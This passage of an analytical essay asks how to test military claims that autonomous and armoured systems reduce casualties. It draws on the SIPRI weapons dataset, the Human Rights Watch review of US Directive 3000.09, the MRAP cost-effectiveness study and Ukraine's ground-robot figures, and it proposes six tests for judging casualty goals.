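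Calls for basic research also complicate the surveys' finding that academic projects are mostly meant to advance knowledge. The 2024 fellowship call invited work "without specific applications" but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. As with Soar, a scientist could honestly describe the work as a study of reasoning even if the department funded it for use in weapons.

Widder and colleagues openly criticise military funding, and their choice of documents reflects an interest in how it draws universities into war. Their account of Mind's Eye, a DARPA programme that began in 2010, focuses on its aim of building a camera that could recognise suspicious behaviour. When DARPA announced in January 2011 that work was starting, it also said that unmanned systems with such cameras could take over ground surveillance from scouts and keep troops out of harm's way. DARPA's call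 for proposals and its later announcement could therefore give readers different ideas of the programme's purpose.

A funding call also describes what an agency hopes to fund, which may differ from what it eventually buys. The researchers note that studying the contracts later awarded would add to their work. Basic and applied research together made up less than a tenth of the Pentagon's research and development spending in 2022. Most of the money goes to later stages, where officials decide whether a machine will have armour, a stretcher or a gun.

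### Checking machines and rules

Boulanin and Verbruggen looked more directly at the machines in their 2017 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They compiled a dataset of 381 military systems with some autonomous function and recorded whether software helped each one with movement, targeting, intelligence, cooperation with other machines or monitoring of its own condition. They found at least 49 weapons in service that could detect possible targets and attack them without human intervention.

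Apart from loitering munitions, those weapons were defensive, such as guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship. This is consistent with a wish to protect crews, and it is better evidence than a speech because navies put the weapons on ships. But the dataset doesn't show why a navy automated a gun. It might have done so to save its sailors, to save an expensive ship, or because no sailor could react in time. The SIPRI study also relied on public information, including manufacturers' descriptions, and predates the war in Ukraine, which made small autonomous drones common.

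A policy review can show what a force allows itself to do. In *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, Human Rights Watch compared the new version of Directive 3000.09 with the 2012 text. It objected that the directive covers the Department of Defense but not other agencies such as the CIA, that officials can waive the senior review, and that "appropriate" human judgment is a weaker standard than meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, so it reads the directive as an opponent, but anyone can check its comparison against the two texts.

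Analysts can find a loophole through this kind of reading, but they cannot tell how often anyone uses it. The Pentagon says so little about its senior reviews that outsiders cannot tell whether it rejects most proposals or approves them all.

### The civilian-harm offices

The recent history of the Pentagon's civilian-harm policy shows that rules also need people to apply them. In August 2022, the department published an action plan that called for specialist staff at headquarters and in the regional commands, and for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past incidents and advise commanders. Congress wrote the centre into law that December. A year later, the department issued Instruction 3000.17, which assigned responsibility for preventing, investigating and responding to civilian harm. By the end of 2023, the department had defined the harm, hired staff and ordered commands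 to publish figures, so an outsider would have had good reason to think that it took the aim seriously.

The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, against the advice of senior officers, but a reader could not learn this from the text of the 2023 instruction. An analyst also has to ask who holds the posts a policy creates, as Senator Gallego did in his letter to Hegseth.

Military lawyers and planners still have to apply the law of war after the closure of the offices, and the closure does not show that more civilians died as a result. The Pentagon still published a total for 2025. But the offices were the natural place to test the claim the United States made at the UN in 2018 that new weapons technology would reduce the danger to civilians. Analysts needed time and records to compare hundreds of incidents before they discovered that troops in Afghanistan were mistaking civilians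 for fighters.

### Armoured vehicles and American deaths

The most convincing way to check a casualty claim is to measure casualties, and the best model comes from crewed vehicles. From 2007 the Pentagon bought about 27,000 mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs) for nearly $50 billion. Their V-shaped hulls deflect the blast from a bomb in the road. The programme's purpose was unusually clear, since officials named the people they wanted to protect and the weapon that was killing them. They also paid for the vehicles quickly.

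In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (2013), the economists Chris Rohlfs of Syracuse University and Ryan Sullivan of the Naval Postgraduate School used restricted military data to test whether spending on armoured vehicles had reduced deaths. The Army had first replaced light vehicles with medium-armoured ones, such as up-armoured Humvees, and later replaced those with MRAPs, so the economists could estimate how each step affected deaths within units.

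The first step, to medium armour, reduced infantry deaths at a cost of between $1.1 million and $24.6 million for each life saved. The economists' preferred estimates fell below $7.5 million, their threshold for good value. Administrative and support units, which faced less danger, saw no reduction. The second step did not appreciably reduce deaths for either group. In a 2012 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The MRAP Boondoggle*, the two economists pointed out that an MRAP cost about $600,000, roughly three times as much as a vehicle with medium armour.

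The Pentagon defended the vehicles. Its MRAP programme office had credited them with saving as many as 40,000 lives, 10,000 in Iraq and 30,000 in Afghanistan, and officials stressed that troops were much more likely to survive a bomb in an MRAP than in a Humvee. The estimate is hard to believe, because the United States had lost about 6,400 military personnel in the two wars by August 2012, and 40,000 more deaths would have made the toll more than seven times as high. Like Zelenskyy's claim about robot missions, the estimate seems to be based on counting everyone exposed to danger as a life saved.

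The claim that MRAPs help troops survive a bomb is much stronger, and it can be true even if the economists are right. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 bombs hit vehicles with medium armour and cause 40 deaths. MRAPs halve the deaths per bomb, but if commanders trust them enough to use roads with twice as many bombs, 2,000 bombs will again cause 40 deaths. The army can now reach more places, which may be very valuable, but it has not reduced its losses. Insurgents can also cancel the benefit by building larger bombs.

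The study's finding of no appreciable reduction does not prove that the effect was zero. Its main results also concern deaths, so they could understate the value of a vehicle that prevented amputations and brain injuries. But the study compared what happened after the purchase with an estimate of what would have happened without it, a comparison that most claims about robots lack.

### Six tests for a casualty goal

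These methods suggest six tests. The MRAP programme would have passed most of them and still fallen short on results, so whether a goal guides a programme is a separate question from whether the programme achieves it.

- **Named population.** The goal specifies whose casualties should fall. SoarTech's slogan fails this test.
- **Baseline.** Somebody has estimated the losses to expect without the new system, or with the same machine under remote control if the claim is about autonomy.
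- **Requirement.** The goal has become something that engineers or units must achieve, for example a robot that can carry a stretcher over rough ground and continue when its link fails.
- **Budget.** There is money for that requirement, and it survives when costs rise.
- **Trial measure.** Tests record casualties, or a close substitute such as the hours people spend in danger, as well as speed and reliability.
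- **Published results.** Outsiders can compare the outcome with the promise.

These tests are poorly suited to the Pentagon's current plans for unmanned systems, because its main 2026 documents contain no promise about casualties. They work better for Ukraine's ground robots, which the government uses on a large scale and says save lives.

| Test | Ukraine's ground robots | Result |
|---|---|---|
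| Named population | Ukrainian service members | Pass |
| Baseline | The ministry counts missions and describes them as lives potentially saved | Fail |
| Requirement | Robots do the dangerous supply and evacuation work, but the totals do not separate deadly routes from quieter ones | Partial |
| Budget | About 30,000 missions a month would be impossible without large and steady purchases | Pass |
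| Trial measure | Public figures cover missions and loads, not casualties or hours of exposure | Fail |
| Published results | Monthly mission totals, but no losses by task | Partial |

The result is better than it may look because Ukraine passes the tests that show whether a government is acting on its goal. Thirty thousand missions a month are more than a ministry would need if it wanted only good publicity.

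Ukraine's shortage of infantry does not undermine its claim that it uses robots to reduce casualties. A commander who sends a robot because he cannot spare four soldiers still keeps those soldiers off the road, and most large programmes have several purposes. The distinction between these purposes matters when they conflict, for instance if a brigade has money for one more robot and must choose between one that carries stretchers and one that carries a machine gun. A record of such choices would be better evidence of priorities than speeches.

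Secrecy is a fair reason for some of the gaps. If Ukraine published its losses among supply troops by route and month, Russia would learn which roads to attack. American officials have similar reasons to withhold the details of weapons reviews, and Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that secret military AGI projects could exist without appearing in their survey. Missing figures should therefore lower an outsider's confidence in a claim, but they are not proof of bad faith. Independent checks are still possible, as Rohlfs and Sullivan showed by publishing conclusions drawn from data that the public could not see.

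Ukraine could do the same, because its brigades did not all receive robots at once. Suppose one brigade gets them in March and a similar one in September, and that before March each suffers 30 casualties for every 1,000 tons of supplies delivered. By August the first brigade's rate has fallen to 12, including casualties among the robots' operators. The second brigade still has no robots, but its rate has fallen to 22 because Russia has moved some drone crews elsewhere. The first brigade's rate fell by 18, but it would probably have fallen by about eight without the robots, so the best estimate of their effect is ten fewer casualties per 1,000 tons.

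Total casualties could still rise. If the first brigade used its robots to increase deliveries from 30 tons a month to 300, its expected casualties would go up from 0.9 a month to 3.6, even though each ton had become much safer to deliver. The extra supplies might save lives in the trenches, so the comparison should also include losses among the troops who receive them. The ministry could give the records to a few vetted researchers and publish only the final ratio, which would not reveal where or when anyone was hit.
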